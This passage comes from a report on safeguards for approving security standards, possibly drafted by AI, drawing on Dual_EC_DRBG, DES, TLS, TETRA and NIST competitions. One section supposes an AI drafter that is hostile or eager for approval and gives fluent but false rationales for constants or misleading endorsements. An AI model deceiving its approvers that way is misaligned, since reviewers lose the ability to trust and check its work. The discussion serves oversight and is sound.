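Specifications of new algorithms must now include a design rationale and the origin of any constants. NIST must publish its reasons for every substantial change to a draft and, as far as the law allows, release any significant security analyses it receives. If another agency's employees designed an algorithm, NIST will name the agency, even if it cannot name the employees. Before adopting another body's standard, it will consider how open that body's process was. NIST also hired more cryptographers. By 2019, according to Kostyuk and Landau, it had more than three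 times as many as when it approved the generator, though still well short of the 40 or so that Rivest had suggested as an initial goal.

The relationship with the NSA changed less than some reviewers wanted. Rivest had asked that all communication with the agency about standards be in writing and on the public record. Kostyuk and Landau write that NIST now accepts submissions only in writing, but under NIST IR 7977 the NSA can still offer information at monthly meetings, and NIST promises only to consider and acknowledge it. NIST must publicly answer a comment such as Gjøsteen's, but it does not have to fix the problem. A public answer to Gjøsteen would at least have made the weakness of NIST's reasons easier to see.

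NIST promised to review these rules every five years. Its publication page for them lists only the 2016 version, so any review since then has not led to a new one.

### Constants from a published rule

A drafter can avoid unexplained constants by generating them with a rule that anyone can repeat. The drafter publishes a starting value, called a seed, and a fixed procedure, usually built on a hash function, that turns the seed into the constants. A programmer can then run the procedure and check that it produces the same constants, without having to judge the design. Felten thought that NIST could easily have done this for Dual_EC_DRBG by choosing new constants at a public ceremony. The standard already contained a suitable procedure, and it required the check for any alternative constants but not for the NSA's.

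The best-known limit of this remedy appears in NIST's digital signature standard, which recommends fifteen elliptic curves, some of which the NSA generated from seeds it chose. NIST has verified that these curves follow from their seeds, but it cannot say how many seeds the NSA tried first. Felten points out that someone who secretly knew that one curve in a million was weak could keep trying seeds until a weak curve appeared. There is no evidence that the NSA did this. Researchers know of no class of weak curves large enough to make it practical, and Preneel says most experts believe the curves are sound. Seeds from a public random process would have removed the doubt with little effort.

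Some constants also cannot be random. The DES tables had to satisfy demanding rules, so the equivalent remedy would have been to publish those rules. A reader in 1977 could then have confirmed that the tables obeyed them. But a reader who had never heard of differential cryptanalysis could not have judged whether the rules were the right ones, or whether resisting some other attack required more rules.

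Finally, a published rule protects only the constants in the document. Kostyuk and Landau cite a Bloomberg report that in 2012 hackers linked to the Chinese government changed the Dual_EC_DRBG constants in Juniper network equipment, giving somebody else a back door. Felten therefore recommended designs in which no choice of constants can create a back door. If that is impossible, he wanted the standard to disclose the risk and explain how to reduce it.

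### Unexplained choices and ignored warnings

The lack of an explanation for a design choice is weak evidence either way about sabotage. Dual_EC_DRBG probably contained a back door, but nobody explained the DES tables either, and they made the cipher stronger. The NSA also improved its own hash function when it changed SHA-0 into SHA-1 without releasing its reasons. The seeds for the elliptic curves remain unexplained, with no known harm. An approver who refused all four choices would have lost two improvements, and one who accepted them all would have approved a probable back door. Four famous cases are far too few to estimate how often an unexplained choice is sabotage.

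An approver who cannot evaluate a choice can still ask what would be lost by refusing it, and that is a better guide. When NIST approved DES, few companies had any cryptographic expertise, and turning down IBM's cipher might have meant having no standard for years. Dual_EC_DRBG was one of four generators in its standard and was orders of magnitude slower than the others, so ordinary users would have lost almost nothing without it. That should have been enough reason to leave it out.

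The other lesson, that reviewers can find a flaw without the approver acting on it, fits both standards well. Critics objected to the DES key from the start, but NIST did not withdraw its support for DES until 2004. Reviewers also caught the flaw in Dual_EC_DRBG, but the approval process failed. NIST did not always ignore its critics, though. It dropped RMAC, an NSA-recommended method for authenticating messages, and according to Preneel, it very quickly corrected a flaw that a researcher found in its digital signature standard in 2001.

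Part of the difference may be what critics could prove. Lowe could show anyone a complete attack on the Needham-Schroeder protocol, whereas Shumow and Ferguson could show only that somebody might hold a secret. NIST treated the lack of proof that anyone did as a reason to carry on. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the bias was a demonstrated defect and NIST left that in too. On both issues, NIST accepted reassurance from the party whose work was in question. An approver can guard against this by deciding in advance which kinds of unresolved objection will block approval, and who other than the drafter may declare one resolved.

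### How far the comparison with an AI drafter goes

The comparison works best for the approver's side. NIST's staff were competent, but they had too little time and a gap in their expertise, and they deferred to a party that clearly knew more. An approver facing a capable AI system is in much the same position. Preneel suspected that NIST's many publications had tired out the cryptographers meant to review them, and AI drafting could make that fatigue much worse. NIST should have asked whether the design could contain a back door. That question is worth asking of any drafter, whether honest, eager for approval or hostile.

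The NSA refused to say where its constants came from, which Kostyuk and Landau rightly call a red flag. An AI system, by contrast, will readily produce a fluent rationale for every constant in its draft, which would satisfy the wording of NIST IR 7977 whether or not the rationale was true. The approver should therefore give credit only for explanations that someone else can check, for example by running the published procedure or testing a table against its stated rules.

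The NSA's conflict of interest was also public knowledge, because intercepting communications is part of its job. Richey's safeguards start from a known conflict like this. An AI system has no official mission to consult, and its developer may not know what its training has taught it to favour. The simplest answer is to apply the safeguards to every AI-written draft, whether or not there is a reason to suspect it.

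The truth about DES and Dual_EC_DRBG came out partly because Coppersmith, who had worked on DES at IBM, and Snowden, who had NSA documents, could reveal it. There may be no such witness to an AI system's reasons. Outside researchers also took about sixteen years to publish what IBM knew in 1974, and nobody knows how long they would need to catch up with an AI drafter that was well ahead of them.

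In one respect, though, the approver of an AI-written draft is better off than NIST was. NIST had a legal duty to consult the NSA, a powerful agency that wanted to protect devices already in use. A standards body can tell an AI system to remove an optional algorithm, or to replace its constants with ones generated in public, before anyone has built a product that depends on the algorithm.

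## Review by committees and invited experts

A committee usually reviews a draft security standard for flaws, often with help from a few invited specialists. An approver who signs because nobody objected relies on these reviewers, so it matters how they work and what they have missed.

### How the reviews work

Committees vary widely in size. The group that developed IEEE 802.11, the Wi-Fi standard, had more than 300 members, and the standard runs to over 3,500 pages, according to *It Takes a Village* (2025). An RFC has a few hundred pages at most, and a small group coordinates it. A large membership does not guarantee that many people read any particular page, and the pages on encryption are among the hardest to read. ISO's national ballots add another layer of delegation. For example, a technical committee handled the UK's part in preparing an international authentication standard, according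 to the foreword of the British edition, BSI's *IT Security techniques* (2019).

A member of the IETF's Security Directorate normally reviews each draft that reaches last call. The directorate consists of the chairs of the IETF's security working groups and other people with technical knowledge of security. About 50 members share about 20 documents a month, so each gets a new one roughly every two months. The reviewer grades the draft on a scale from "Ready" to "Not ready" and sends comments to its authors and to the IESG. The IETF tells reviewers that their main purpose is to save the area directors' time by showing them which documents need attention, and it calls improving the documents "important, but clearly secondary". A bad review does not block a document, though it may persuade a member of the IESG to block it.

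Some of these reviews are very short. Atkins (2021) reviewed a draft on web caching, gave the summary "Ready to Publish", and entered "N/A" under details. Atkins may have read the draft carefully and found nothing wrong, but an approver could not tell that from the review.

For cryptography that needs closer analysis, the security area turns to the Crypto Forum Research Group (CFRG), part of the IETF's research counterpart, and its Crypto Review Panel. The panel currently has ten members serving two-year terms. A reviewer typically gets two to four weeks and publishes the review on the CFRG's mailing list, but its recommendations are not binding. According to the IETF, the CFRG relies on volunteers' goodwill, so documents can get too little scrutiny or wait too long for it. The panel is meant to fix this, although it also depends on volunteers.

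Smyshlyaev, one of the CFRG's chairs, explained in 2023 that panel members judge a draft by the current state of research and do no new research during the review. This works well for designs that resemble ones researchers have already studied. Authors who propose a new mechanism to the CFRG also provide security proofs. But if an AI system drafts something unlike existing designs, a panel member may find no research to consult, and a few weeks is too short to do much new research. More drafts would also strain the system. If AI tools doubled the number, each member of the Security Directorate would get a new document every month instead of every two months.

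### Four flawed standards

Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP) was the first encryption scheme for Wi-Fi. *Dragonblood*, by Vanhoef and Ronen, dates it to 1999. The IEEE's 802.11 committee approved it, but in 2001 three outside cryptographers, Scott Fluhrer, Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir, showed that an eavesdropper who collected enough traffic could work out the secret key because of how WEP used the RC4 cipher. WEP was deprecated in 2004. It is unclear how much cryptographic advice the committee took before approving it, so WEP may be a case of too little expert review rather than of experts missing something. Fluhrer now sits on the CFRG's review panel.

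ISO/IEC 9798 is a better test, because experts had already examined it several times. It specifies protocols that let two parties confirm each other's identity, as the Needham-Schroeder protocol does, and several other standards require it. Outsiders had reported weaknesses over the years, and the committee had issued corrections, most recently in 2010. CRYPTREC, a committee set up by the Japanese government to evaluate cryptography, then asked for a new analysis. In *Provably Repairing the ISO/IEC 9798 Standard for Entity Authentication*, Basin, Cremers and Meier (2012) examined 17 protocols and found attacks on five of them and on two variants. In the simplest attack, an intruder sends Alice's message back to her and she accepts it as the reply, which is possible only if she can start a session with her own identity.

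Some of these weaknesses were new, but others had already been reported and were still in the standard. At least one flawed protocol had been in the standard since 1998. A 2010 amendment added another, which is vulnerable only in some implementations. An earlier analysis had reported "no attack" on two of the protocols that Basin and colleagues broke, because it did not consider one class of attack.

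The committee's standard neither described what an attacker could do nor defined the security properties that its protocols should have, so reviewers had no precise claim to test. Basin and colleagues concluded that existing design rules would not have prevented most of the weaknesses. Two of the flawed protocols obey Abadi and Needham's rule about naming the parties, which the Needham-Schroeder protocol broke. The researchers also thought that most users of the standard needed only weak authentication and would not suffer a breach. The committee accepted their repairs, which came with machine-checked proofs, and agreed to update the standard. ISO/IEC's *IT Security techniques* (2019) is the current edition of the part on digital signatures, and ISO confirmed it in February 2026.

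Dragonfly lets a device and a network that share a password agree on a strong key, and it is meant to stop an eavesdropper from testing password guesses offline. Some participants objected to it during the CFRG's review, but it still became an RFC in 2015 and part of WPA3, the newest Wi-Fi security scheme, in 2018. In 2019, Vanhoef and Ronen reported that side channels, such as the time a calculation takes, leaked enough information for an attacker to test guesses offline. They found severe vulnerabilities in every implementation and proposed design changes that were being adopted when their paper appeared.

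An approver with no skill in cryptography could have learned of the objections to Dragonfly, but deciding what to do about them would have been harder. Many drafts attract objections, so an approver who refused every disputed design would approve very little.

ETSI standardised the TETRA radio system in 1995, and most of the world's police forces use it (Wetzels, Bokslag and Meijer, *All Cops Are Broadcasting*, 2023). ETSI published the standard but kept the encryption algorithms secret. Only radio manufacturers and others who signed a strict non-disclosure agreement could see them (Zetter, *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*). Wetzels, Bokslag and Meijer, from a Dutch security firm, obtained the algorithms anyway and published the first public in-depth analysis in 2023. They found five vulnerabilities. The worst was in a cipher meant for export,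 which reduced its key to 32 bits, so an ordinary computer could try every possible key.

Schneier (2025), in *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios*, attributes the flaws' 28-year survival to the secrecy of the algorithms. Secrecy might still have been worthwhile if it had kept the algorithms from attackers, but Meijer and Bokslag (2023) thought the most capable adversaries probably had them already, through theft or through manufacturers in their own countries. If so, secrecy mostly kept the algorithms from people who would have reported the flaws.

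### Fixing TLS after publication and before it

The history of TLS allows a rough comparison between two ways of using experts. *Reactive and Proactive Standardisation of TLS* (Paterson and van der Merwe, 2016) and *An Analysis of the Transport Layer Security Protocol* (van der Merwe, 2018) both describe this history. Up to version 1.2, published in 2008, the IETF followed what van der Merwe calls a "design-release-break-patch" cycle. The working group published a version, researchers attacked it, and the group issued a fix or changed the next version.

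Researchers often saw the trouble coming years ahead. These are five of the cases in van der Merwe's account:

| Weakness | Known since | Later attack | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable starting values for encryption | 1995 | BEAST, 2011 | 16 |
| Interaction between different cipher options | 1996 | Logjam, 2015 | 19 |
| Information leaking through compression | 2002 | CRIME, 2012 | 10 |
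| Collisions in the MD5 hash function | 2005 | SLOTH, 2016 | 11 |
| A small timing difference left in TLS 1.1 | 2006 | Lucky 13, 2013 | 7 |

The working group knew about the timing difference when it published TLS 1.1, but did not believe anyone could exploit it. Fixing it properly in one widely used program later took about 500 lines of new code. According to van der Merwe, people in the TLS community repeatedly seemed to need a working attack before they would act. NIST had reasoned similarly about Dual_EC_DRBG.

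The table makes the working group look worse than it was, because it contains only warnings that proved right. Others may have proved wrong, and acting on every one would have taken a lot of work. The group also had reasons to delay. After an attack in 1998 on the way TLS formatted some encrypted messages, it kept the old format so new versions would work with earlier ones, and added a countermeasure. Researchers kept finding new variants of the attack. When the group did act, users were slow to follow. TLS 1.1 removed the predictable starting values in 2006, but in early 2018 about 90% of the websites in one survey still supported TLS 1.0.

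A correction can also fail to reach later writers. The text of an RFC never changes after publication, and the IETF lists known mistakes separately as errata. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) took 2,321 verified errata and searched for the faulty passages in a sample of FineWeb, a collection of web text for training language models. For 60 of the errata, the faulty passage still appeared in pages collected more than a month after someone had reported the mistake, and the corrected text also appeared for only two of those 60. Although the 60 are under 3% of the errata checked, an AI drafter may have learned some of these mistakes as if they were correct.

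The IETF began drafting TLS 1.3 in spring 2014 and published it in 2018. Before publication, the working group invited researchers to attack the drafts. One team, which included van der Merwe, found that an attacker could impersonate a user if a proposed addition were made to the tenth draft. The working group could still fix the design by editing the draft, and the team later showed that a revised draft met its main security goals.

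This is good evidence for inviting analysis early, but the comparison is far from controlled. The designers of TLS 1.3 could learn from two decades of attacks on its predecessors, and researchers had better tools by then. TLS was also famous enough to attract academics, who had already published dozens of papers about it. An obscure protocol may not attract any analysis, even if its working group invites it.

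### No measured miss rate

An approver cannot work out from these histories how often committee review fails. That requires knowing what share of the security flaws in drafts reviewers miss, which nobody appears to have measured.

The IETF's errata are limited evidence of what review misses. *Errare humanum est* (McQuistin, Karan and colleagues, 2023) studied all 6,759 reports filed from 2001 to 2022, of which 3,471 concerned technical content. Of the RFCs from the security area, 39% had at least one report, compared with about 33% of standards-track RFCs in general. These counts don't show how serious the errors were, because the RFC Editor's *Errata in RFCs* offers only two types, technical and editorial, and a technical erratum may be anything from a wrong number in an example to a serious vulnerability. The number of errata also depends partly on how many people read a document. TLS 1.3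 had 40, among the most of any RFC, although few standards have had more careful review.

*The Fault in Our Drafts* (Jacobsen, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct count for one family of standards, the roughly 50 RFCs on RPKI, a system that helps internet networks check who may announce which addresses. Of 52 known vulnerabilities in RPKI, the researchers traced 24 to flaws in the RFCs rather than to programmers' mistakes. They found 12 separate problems in the specifications, some of them vague or contradictory requirements. Reviewers missed a good deal, but the share they missed is unknown because nobody knows how many flaws they caught. The researchers also started from problems that had appeared in practice, so they could not count flaws that had caused no visible trouble.

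The analysis of ISO/IEC 9798 comes closer to showing how often standardized protocols are flawed, because Basin and colleagues checked every protocol in the parts they studied. They found attacks on five of 17, or 29%. The standard had a history of reported weaknesses, so this figure may be too high for standards in general.

Famous failures have a stronger selection bias. People write about WEP because it broke, and hardly anyone writes about a standard that works. McQuistin and colleagues' data included 4,373 standards-track RFCs, and a dozen notorious failures would be little evidence about the rest. Selection bias can also make review look better than it is. In 2022 TETRA would have counted as a success, with 27 years of use and no published break, because outsiders had been unable to examine its ciphers. Committee and expert review therefore has case histories but no measured miss rate.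 A standards body could estimate one by paying a strong team to re-examine a random sample of approved standards, though the estimate would leave out any flaws that team also missed.

### The defenders' case

Defenders of expert review can fairly object that its successes are hard to see. When a reviewer finds a flaw in a draft, the authors change a few lines and the public never hears about it. The impersonation flaw in the draft of TLS 1.3 is well documented only because academics found it and wrote a paper. The Security Directorate's list of problems that its reviewers have repeatedly found shows that they catch some flaws, but not how serious those flaws were.

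The best figures in favour of expert review come from outside security. A team called the YANG Doctors reviews drafts that use YANG, a language for describing how to configure network equipment. McQuistin and colleagues compared 44 RFCs that the team had reviewed with 38 that it had not. Within two years of publication, 11 of the reviewed documents (25%) had at least one erratum, compared with 18 of the others (47%). Reviewed documents also had about a third as many technical errata on average. The breadth of general discussion, measured by the number of IETF areas represented in the emails about a draft, had no correlation with the errata the draft later attracted.

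This suggests that a few readers with the right skill are more useful than many without it. But nobody assigned the reviews at random, and the IETF introduced an automatic YANG checker in 2016, which may explain part of the improvement. YANG mistakes are also often easier to recognise than subtle flaws in a security protocol, so the result may not apply to security protocols.

### What separates the catches from the misses

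A handful of cases cannot prove which features make review work, but several differences recur, most clearly in openness. Outsiders found the published flaws in all four standards, and TETRA's lasted longest because outsiders could not examine the standard. Errata show a similar pattern. Between 2018 and 2022, 72% of the people who reported errata had sent fewer than five emails to the responsible working group in the three years before publication. But publishing a text gives skilled people no particular reason to review it, and WEP became a standard with a serious flaw even though anyone could read its published text.

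Somebody also has to be responsible for the result. *Two-Lane Publication Model for Cryptographic Mechanisms* (Sullivan, 2026) discusses EdDSA, a signature algorithm that the CFRG published as an RFC in 2017. The RFC did not fully specify how to check a signature, so different products can disagree about whether the same signature is valid. Several errata are waiting for a new edition, but no IETF working group owns the document. Sullivan, who is a CFRG chair, thinks that more structured review might have caught the gaps. The reviewers were cryptographers working in their own field, so the gaps were not mainly due to a lack of expertise.

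TLS 1.3 was drafted over four years, so researchers could analyse one draft and then return to a later one. A panel reviewer with a few weeks can do much less. The review also has to come early enough to change the design. Sullivan reports that some working groups discover only at last call that they need a cryptographer, which can add months and force major changes under time pressure. Sullivan recommends asking for the review before the working group's own last call, and consulting the panel during the design if the cryptography is new.

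A duty to answer objections is the most useful feature of a review for an approver who cannot judge the cryptography. Dragonfly's critics and the researchers who warned about TLS had already done the difficult work of finding problems. Sullivan proposes that a working group record whether it accepted each of the panel's findings, rejected it with reasons, or made it irrelevant by changing the design. The proposal was only an individual's draft, which expired in September 2026, but an approver can ask for the same record now. The approver can check that every finding has an answer without any cryptographic skill, but judging the answers requires it, so the approver should ask the person who raised the objection, or another cryptographer who did not work on the draft, whether the reply settles it.

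## Open competitions and public attempts to break a design

Most reviewers of standards are volunteers with a few weeks to spare and little to gain from finding a flaw. A cryptographic competition gives skilled people a reason to look for one. The standards body asks for designs, publishes them, and invites everyone, including rival designers, to try to break them. It then chooses among those that survive.

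### How a competition runs

*Status Report on the First Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes* (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2024) describes the start of NIST's current competition for new digital signature schemes. NIST published its requirements in September 2022 and had received 50 submissions by June 2023. Each submission had to include a written specification, working code, test values with known answers, and statements about intellectual property. The designers also had to summarise the known attacks and estimate how much computation they would need. NIST accepted 40 submissions as complete, without yet considering whether they were secure, and put them online for the public to attack.

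A round usually lasts a year or more. Anyone can send comments, which NIST posts in full, and researchers publish longer write-ups of attacks as papers. More than a year into the second round, Liu (2025), in *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, was still asking people to look for attacks and for errors in the specifications and security proofs. At the end of a round, NIST considers security first, then cost and speed, then qualities such as simplicity. It publishes a report naming the designs that go forward, and their teams may revise them before the next round.

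Many attacks end in a demonstration that an approver can follow as easily as Lowe's, such as a program that computes the secret key from the public key.

NIST has used this process for three major sets of standards:

| Competition | Call for designs | Accepted | Later rounds | Chosen | Standard published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES (cipher) | 1997 | 15 | 5 | Rijndael, 2000 | 2001 |
| SHA-3 (hash function) | 2007 | 51 | 14, then 5 | Keccak, 2012 | 2015 |
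| Post-quantum | 2016 | 69 | 26, then 15 | Four designs in 2022, one in 2025 | Three in 2024, two still to come |

AES replaced DES, and its designers, unlike those of DES, explained their choices in public. NIST started the SHA-3 competition after researchers found serious weaknesses in older hash functions. It held the post-quantum competition to find encryption and signature schemes that would resist a large quantum computer, which could break the public-key methods in common use. Many of the entries relied on fairly new mathematics, so the competition was a hard test of what public attempts to break a design can find.

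### What became of 69 designs

In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, Bernstein (2023) measured how often post-quantum designs failed after passing each stage. The study compares three groups: all 69 designs that NIST posted in 2017, the 48 that nobody had publicly broken by the end of round 1, and the 28 that NIST selected for round 2 in January 2019. (NIST's list had 26 names. Some of them combined several original designs, and Bernstein left out two that had changed too much to count as the originals.) Because the set of designs was famous and the selections had really taken place, Bernstein had little room to choose data that would produce a striking result.

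NIST required every design to be at least as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key, where an attacker may have to try up to 2¹²⁸ keys. Bernstein counts a design as broken if published work shows that an attacker can defeat its claimed security with less effort than that. He judges each design as submitted in 2017, with the smallest parameters its designers proposed. Parameters are sizes, such as key length, and larger ones usually make a design slower but harder to break. He does not count software bugs, and he treats a design as unbroken if the effort an attack requires is unclear.

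| Group | Designs | Known broken by November 2023 | Known-failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Not broken in round 1 | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Selected by NIST for round 2 | 28 | 10 | 36% |

Round 1 lasted just over a year and exposed 21 of the 33 designs known to be broken, or 64%. That share will fall if more designs are broken. An approver who took a clean first round as proof of security would have been wrong about at least 12 of the 48 designs that had one, or 25%.

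Bernstein records demonstrated attacks on 14 of the 21 designs that fell in round 1, and one of these attacks ran faster than the design's own software. Of the 12 later breaks, six had demonstrated attacks. The other six rest on estimates of between 2⁷⁰ and 2⁹⁷ operations, which is far below the target but still a great deal of computation.

The post-quantum designs may have been no weaker than new designs usually are. In the first round, 30% of them were broken. Bernstein had earlier estimated, from the 15 AES candidates, that about a third of new designs are publicly broken within a year.

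### Did NIST's selection help?

The most surprising figure in the study is the 36% failure rate among the unbroken designs NIST kept. Ten of those 28 designs had failed by November 2023, compared with two of the 20 unbroken designs it dropped. Bernstein calculates that someone choosing at random would have done this badly less than one time in 100.

That calculation probably overstates the result. If we take the 12 failures as given, a random choice of 28 designs would include at least ten of them about four times in 100. The failures were also related, as Bernstein acknowledges. A single paper broke four of NIST's ten, which all used the same kind of mathematics, and another attack broke two more that were closely related to each other. If each of these families counts as one design, six of NIST's 24 selections failed, and a random choice would do at least that badly about one time in five.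 The known-failure rate among designs that survived round 1 also falls, from 25% to 18%, which is still high.

Bernstein suggests two explanations for the gap. NIST may have favoured fast designs, which may tend to be less secure, or its choices may have attracted more attackers. If attackers mostly ignored the designs that NIST dropped, some of those designs may have flaws that nobody has looked for. Bernstein points out that several of the dropped designs, though not all, closely resemble selected ones and so shared in the scrutiny. The data cannot distinguish between the two explanations, but they give an approver no reason to think that NIST's choice in 2019 added much security beyond removing designs that were already broken.

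Bernstein is not a neutral observer, since he entered several designs in the competition, including one that NIST chose (SPHINCS+) and one that it rejected (NTRU Prime), and has gone to court to obtain NIST's records. But he published the data, and NIST's own list of designs broken in round 1 differs from his on only three designs. A more serious limitation is that the study uses the smallest parameters, and some of the broken designs might be safe at larger sizes. But it also counts unclear cases as unbroken, which lowers the figures. The study does not compare competitions with other ways of developing standards, so it cannot show whether they work better or worse than committees.

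### Three late breaks

SIKE was a method for agreeing on a secret key, based on maps between elliptic curves called isogenies. People liked its small keys. NIST's *Third Round Status Report*, published in July 2022, kept SIKE under consideration for a fourth round. A few weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke its smallest current version in about ten minutes on a single processor core. Improved attacks soon broke a larger version in 11 seconds. Castryck and Decru's attack came 11 years after the idea behind SIKE became public. It used a theorem from 1997 to exploit extra information about the secret maps, which SIKE published so that the two parties could arrive at the same key.

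Rainbow, a signature scheme published in 2005, came even closer to becoming a standard. It was one of three finalists for signatures when Ward Beullens showed, in 2022, how to recover a secret key in an average of 53 hours on an ordinary laptop.

Researchers broke SIKE and Rainbow before NIST had standardised either, so the later rounds worked as intended. But in 2003 NESSIE, a European project that evaluated cryptographic designs through an open call, recommended another signature scheme, SFLASH, for cheap smart cards. Four years later Vivien Dubois, Pierre-Alain Fouque, Adi Shamir and Jacques Stern found an attack that could forge a signature in about a second, after a few minutes of preparation using only the public key.

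An approver could not have predicted any of these breaks from the public record. Before each attack appeared, experts had studied the design for years, and no break was known at the sizes its designers recommended. More time makes a late break less likely, but nobody has enough data to say how quickly the risk falls.

### The designs that became standards

None of the ten broken designs that NIST selected in 2019 became a standard. In 2022 NIST chose Kyber for key agreement and Dilithium, Falcon and SPHINCS+ for signatures. In 2025 it added HQC, a second key-agreement method, and NIST's *HQC Announced as a 4th Round Selection* put the final standard about two years away. All five were among Bernstein's 28, and none was known to be broken in November 2023.

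This is a better record than 36%, as expected after several more years of attack. But five is a small sample. If each design had an independent 25% chance of failing, all five would still survive about 24% of the time. The designs are also not independent, since Kyber, Dilithium and Falcon all rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack on lattices that an internal version of its Claude model had found. It applies to the kind of lattice used in ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the standardised forms of Kyber and Dilithium. A panel of cryptographers reviewed the results in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The attack would need far more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already impractical. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers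 say* (Martin, 2026) reports the panel's estimate that it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even at the lowest security levels.

So both standards remain unbroken, by Bernstein's definition as well as in practice. However, the result means that larger keys add much less protection against a quantum computer than people had believed. CIRG expects the attack to improve and does not know whether the improvements will threaten the standards. It advises organisations to keep adopting the standards, and strongly recommends that NIST standardise more designs based on different mathematics, even if they are less efficient.

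The winners of the two older competitions have held up well. AES has been a standard for 25 years and SHA-3 for 11, and nobody has published a practical attack on the full version of either.

### The signature competition in 2026

NIST started the signature competition because two of its three chosen post-quantum signature schemes depend on lattices. In October 2024, NIST cut the 40 accepted designs to 14. Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2026) explained in NIST IR 8610, published in May 2026, why nine of those advanced to a third round. NIST expects that round to last about two years (*Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates*, 2026).

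The second round was difficult, according to *NIST Narrows the Field* (2026), an account of the report. Four of the nine designs belong to a family called Unbalanced Oil and Vinegar (UOV), which dates from 1999. In 2025 Ran published an attack that took three of the four proposed versions of UOV itself below their security targets and weakened a related design, MAYO. SNOVA, which has the smallest public keys in the family, was the worst affected. Le, Bros and colleagues (2025), some of them members of NIST's own team, reported in *Exploiting SNOVA's Structure in the Wedge Product Attack* that every version of SNOVA updated for the second round was broken. Of the four designs in the family, only QR-UOV was unharmed.

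NIST kept all four anyway. Nobody had broken the underlying construction, different parameters seemed to restore security, and no other family offered the same combination of very short signatures and fast checking. NIST said it was unlikely to standardise any of the four without a further round. It dropped five other designs, partly for reasons unrelated to any attack. RYDE, for example, lost to a similar but faster design.

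These are reasonable decisions for a competition, since an interesting design with a repairable flaw deserves more study. But they mean a design can be a "third-round NIST candidate" just after its previous version was broken. An AI drafter could truthfully use the phrase to justify including SNOVA in a protocol, and an approver might easily take it for an endorsement. An approver can check such a claim without special knowledge, because NIST posts the comments on each candidate and PQShield's *History* lists attacks with their dates.

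The number of candidates has already fallen again, from nine to eight. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* marks HAWK, the only lattice design among the nine, as withdrawn. Its team pulled it in July, less than eleven weeks after NIST had advanced it, following an attack that Qtonic Quantum (2026) reports was credited to an AI model. HAWK had survived two public rounds, as many as any of the remaining designs.

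### Years, rivals and prestige

Competitions are slow. AES took more than four years from the call for designs to the published standard, and the first post-quantum standards took nearly eight. In Bernstein's data, 12 of the 33 breaks came after the first year, so a shorter process would have missed many of them. Few working groups would wait eight years for a protocol, and an organisation that uses AI to draft one probably wants to save time.

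Rival designers do much of the attacking. Bernstein helped break four of the 21 designs that fell in round 1. Beullens helped break three, and later broke Rainbow. He is now on the teams behind UOV, MAYO and FAEST, three of the remaining signature candidates. People like these already understand the mathematics, and they gain when a competing design fails. An ordinary protocol draft usually has no competitor, and its reviewers may belong to the working group that wants it finished.

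Breaking a well-known candidate also builds a researcher's reputation, which breaking an obscure protocol may not. The attacks on Rainbow and SIKE both appeared at leading cryptography conferences. But expert attention is limited even in a competition. Relatively few cryptographers can fully analyse SQIsign, the remaining isogeny-based signature scheme.

An approver can still benefit from past competitions by insisting that a draft use their winners, such as AES or SHA-3, instead of a new primitive. That is usually an easy request, and if the drafter resists, the approver can ask an independent cryptographer whether the reason is good. But the protocol built from those primitives will not have been through a competition, and a protocol can fail even when its encryption is sound, as the Needham-Schroeder protocol did.

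## Security proofs and formal models

When a committee finds no flaw, or a design survives a competition, people have looked for attacks and found none. A security proof can go further by ruling out every attack of a stated kind, including attacks nobody has thought of. Proofs also suit protocols, which rarely get their own competitions. Approvers will mostly see two types of proof: reductions, which cryptographers traditionally write by hand, and symbolic analyses, in which a program searches a formal model of the protocol for attacks.

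### A reduction, step by step

A reduction proof shows that anyone who could break a design could also solve some problem that experts believe is infeasible. One of the shortest such proofs is for a signature scheme that Leslie Lamport published in 1979. The scheme uses a one-way function f, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

For 256-bit messages, the signer picks 256 pairs of random numbers, one pair for each bit, and keeps them secret. The public key is the list of values f gives for these 512 numbers. To sign a message, the signer reveals one number from each pair, the first if the bit is 0 and the second if it is 1. Anyone can apply f to the revealed numbers and compare the results with the public key.

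The theorem is that an attacker who has obtained one signature cannot sign a different message. To prove it, suppose that some program, the forger, can do this with probability p. The forger then helps to reverse f:

1. Take a value y that somebody computed by applying f to a random number. The task is to find a number x for which f(x) = y.
2. Make a public key in the usual way, but put y in one of the 512 places, picked at random. The forger cannot tell this key from an ordinary one.
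3. Let the forger request a signature on one message. Half the time, signing it would require the unknown number behind y, and the attempt fails. Otherwise, sign normally.
4. With probability p, the forger returns a valid signature on another message. The two messages differ in at least one bit, and there is at least a 1 in 256 chance that y belongs to such a bit. If it does, the forged signature contains a suitable x.

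The whole attempt succeeds with probability at least p × 1/2 × 1/256, or p/512. So if nobody can reverse f with probability above q, nobody can forge a signature with probability above 512q. The factor of 512 weakens the guarantee a little. If q is 2⁻¹²⁸, the proof only limits the probability of forgery to 2⁻¹¹⁹.

The argument is sound, but it covers only one signature per key, and it depends on f being one-way, which nobody has proved for any function. A signer who uses a key twice reveals both numbers in many of the pairs, and an attacker can combine them to sign other messages. An AI-drafted specification could correctly describe this scheme as provably secure and still require devices to reuse their keys.

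### A symbolic analysis, step by step

Tamarin and ProVerif are the best-known programs for analysing protocols. The Needham-Schroeder protocol is a good example of how Tamarin works.

An analyst writes each party's behaviour as rules. For example, if Alice has started a run with somebody and receives her own nonce along with a new one, she sends the new one back, encrypted with that person's key. Other rules describe the attacker, who can usually read, block, alter and invent messages but can decrypt them only with the right key. The analyst then states a property, such as "whenever Bob finishes a run with Alice, Alice had started a run with Bob."

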